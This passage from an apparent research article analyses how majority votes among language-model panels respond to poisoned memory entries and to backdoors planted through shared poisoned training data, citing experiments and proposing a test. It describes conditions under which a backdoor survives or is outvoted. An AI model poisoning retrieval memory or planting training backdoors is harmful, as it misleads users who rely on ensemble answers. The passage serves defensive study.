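A panel member is very unlikely to repeat the attacker's specific claim without having seen it, so the third column is effectively an upper limit on how often the average member repeats it. With two false entries, the vote produced the claim 80.0% of the time, but at most about 68% of the individual answers could have contained it. With three false entries, the gap was again at least 12 points.

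This is measured evidence that poisoning can make a vote repeat a false claim more often than its average member does. Sharma does not report how often the separate answers were right, so the results do not show whether the vote was also less accurate. A larger memory helped for the same reason that smaller resamples help in bagging. With 20 genuine entries and one false one, a quarter of the answers could draw on the false entry, and the vote repeated the false claim only 8.0% of the time.

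### Poisoned training data that reaches several models

When a panel consists of repeated answers from one backdoored model, the one-half threshold applies to the share of tries on which the backdoor works. Taking a majority vote makes the backdoor more reliable if that share is above one half and less reliable if it is below. This assumes that the question has two possible answers and that the model answers correctly whenever the backdoor fails.

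Different models can share a backdoor if they train on the same poisoned pages, and the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that large models are about as exposed as small ones. If the backdoor works in every model on the panel, the vote fails too. But developers differ in how they filter data and further train their models, which may remove the backdoor from some models. On inputs with the trigger, a five-model vote is less accurate than its average member if the backdoor survives in three models, but if it survives in only two, the other three can outvote them.

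The experiments on model panels do not show which of these outcomes is likely. Stan and Napoletano mention poisoned training as one way a member could turn hostile, but their adversaries followed instructions or a program. Sharma put false entries in a memory, and Souly and colleagues tested their models one at a time. To test this directly, researchers would train several different models on training sets containing the same poisoned documents, then report the error rates of each model and of their vote on inputs with the trigger. They would also need to include realistic filtering and later training, because these determine how many members the poison still affects when the panel votes.
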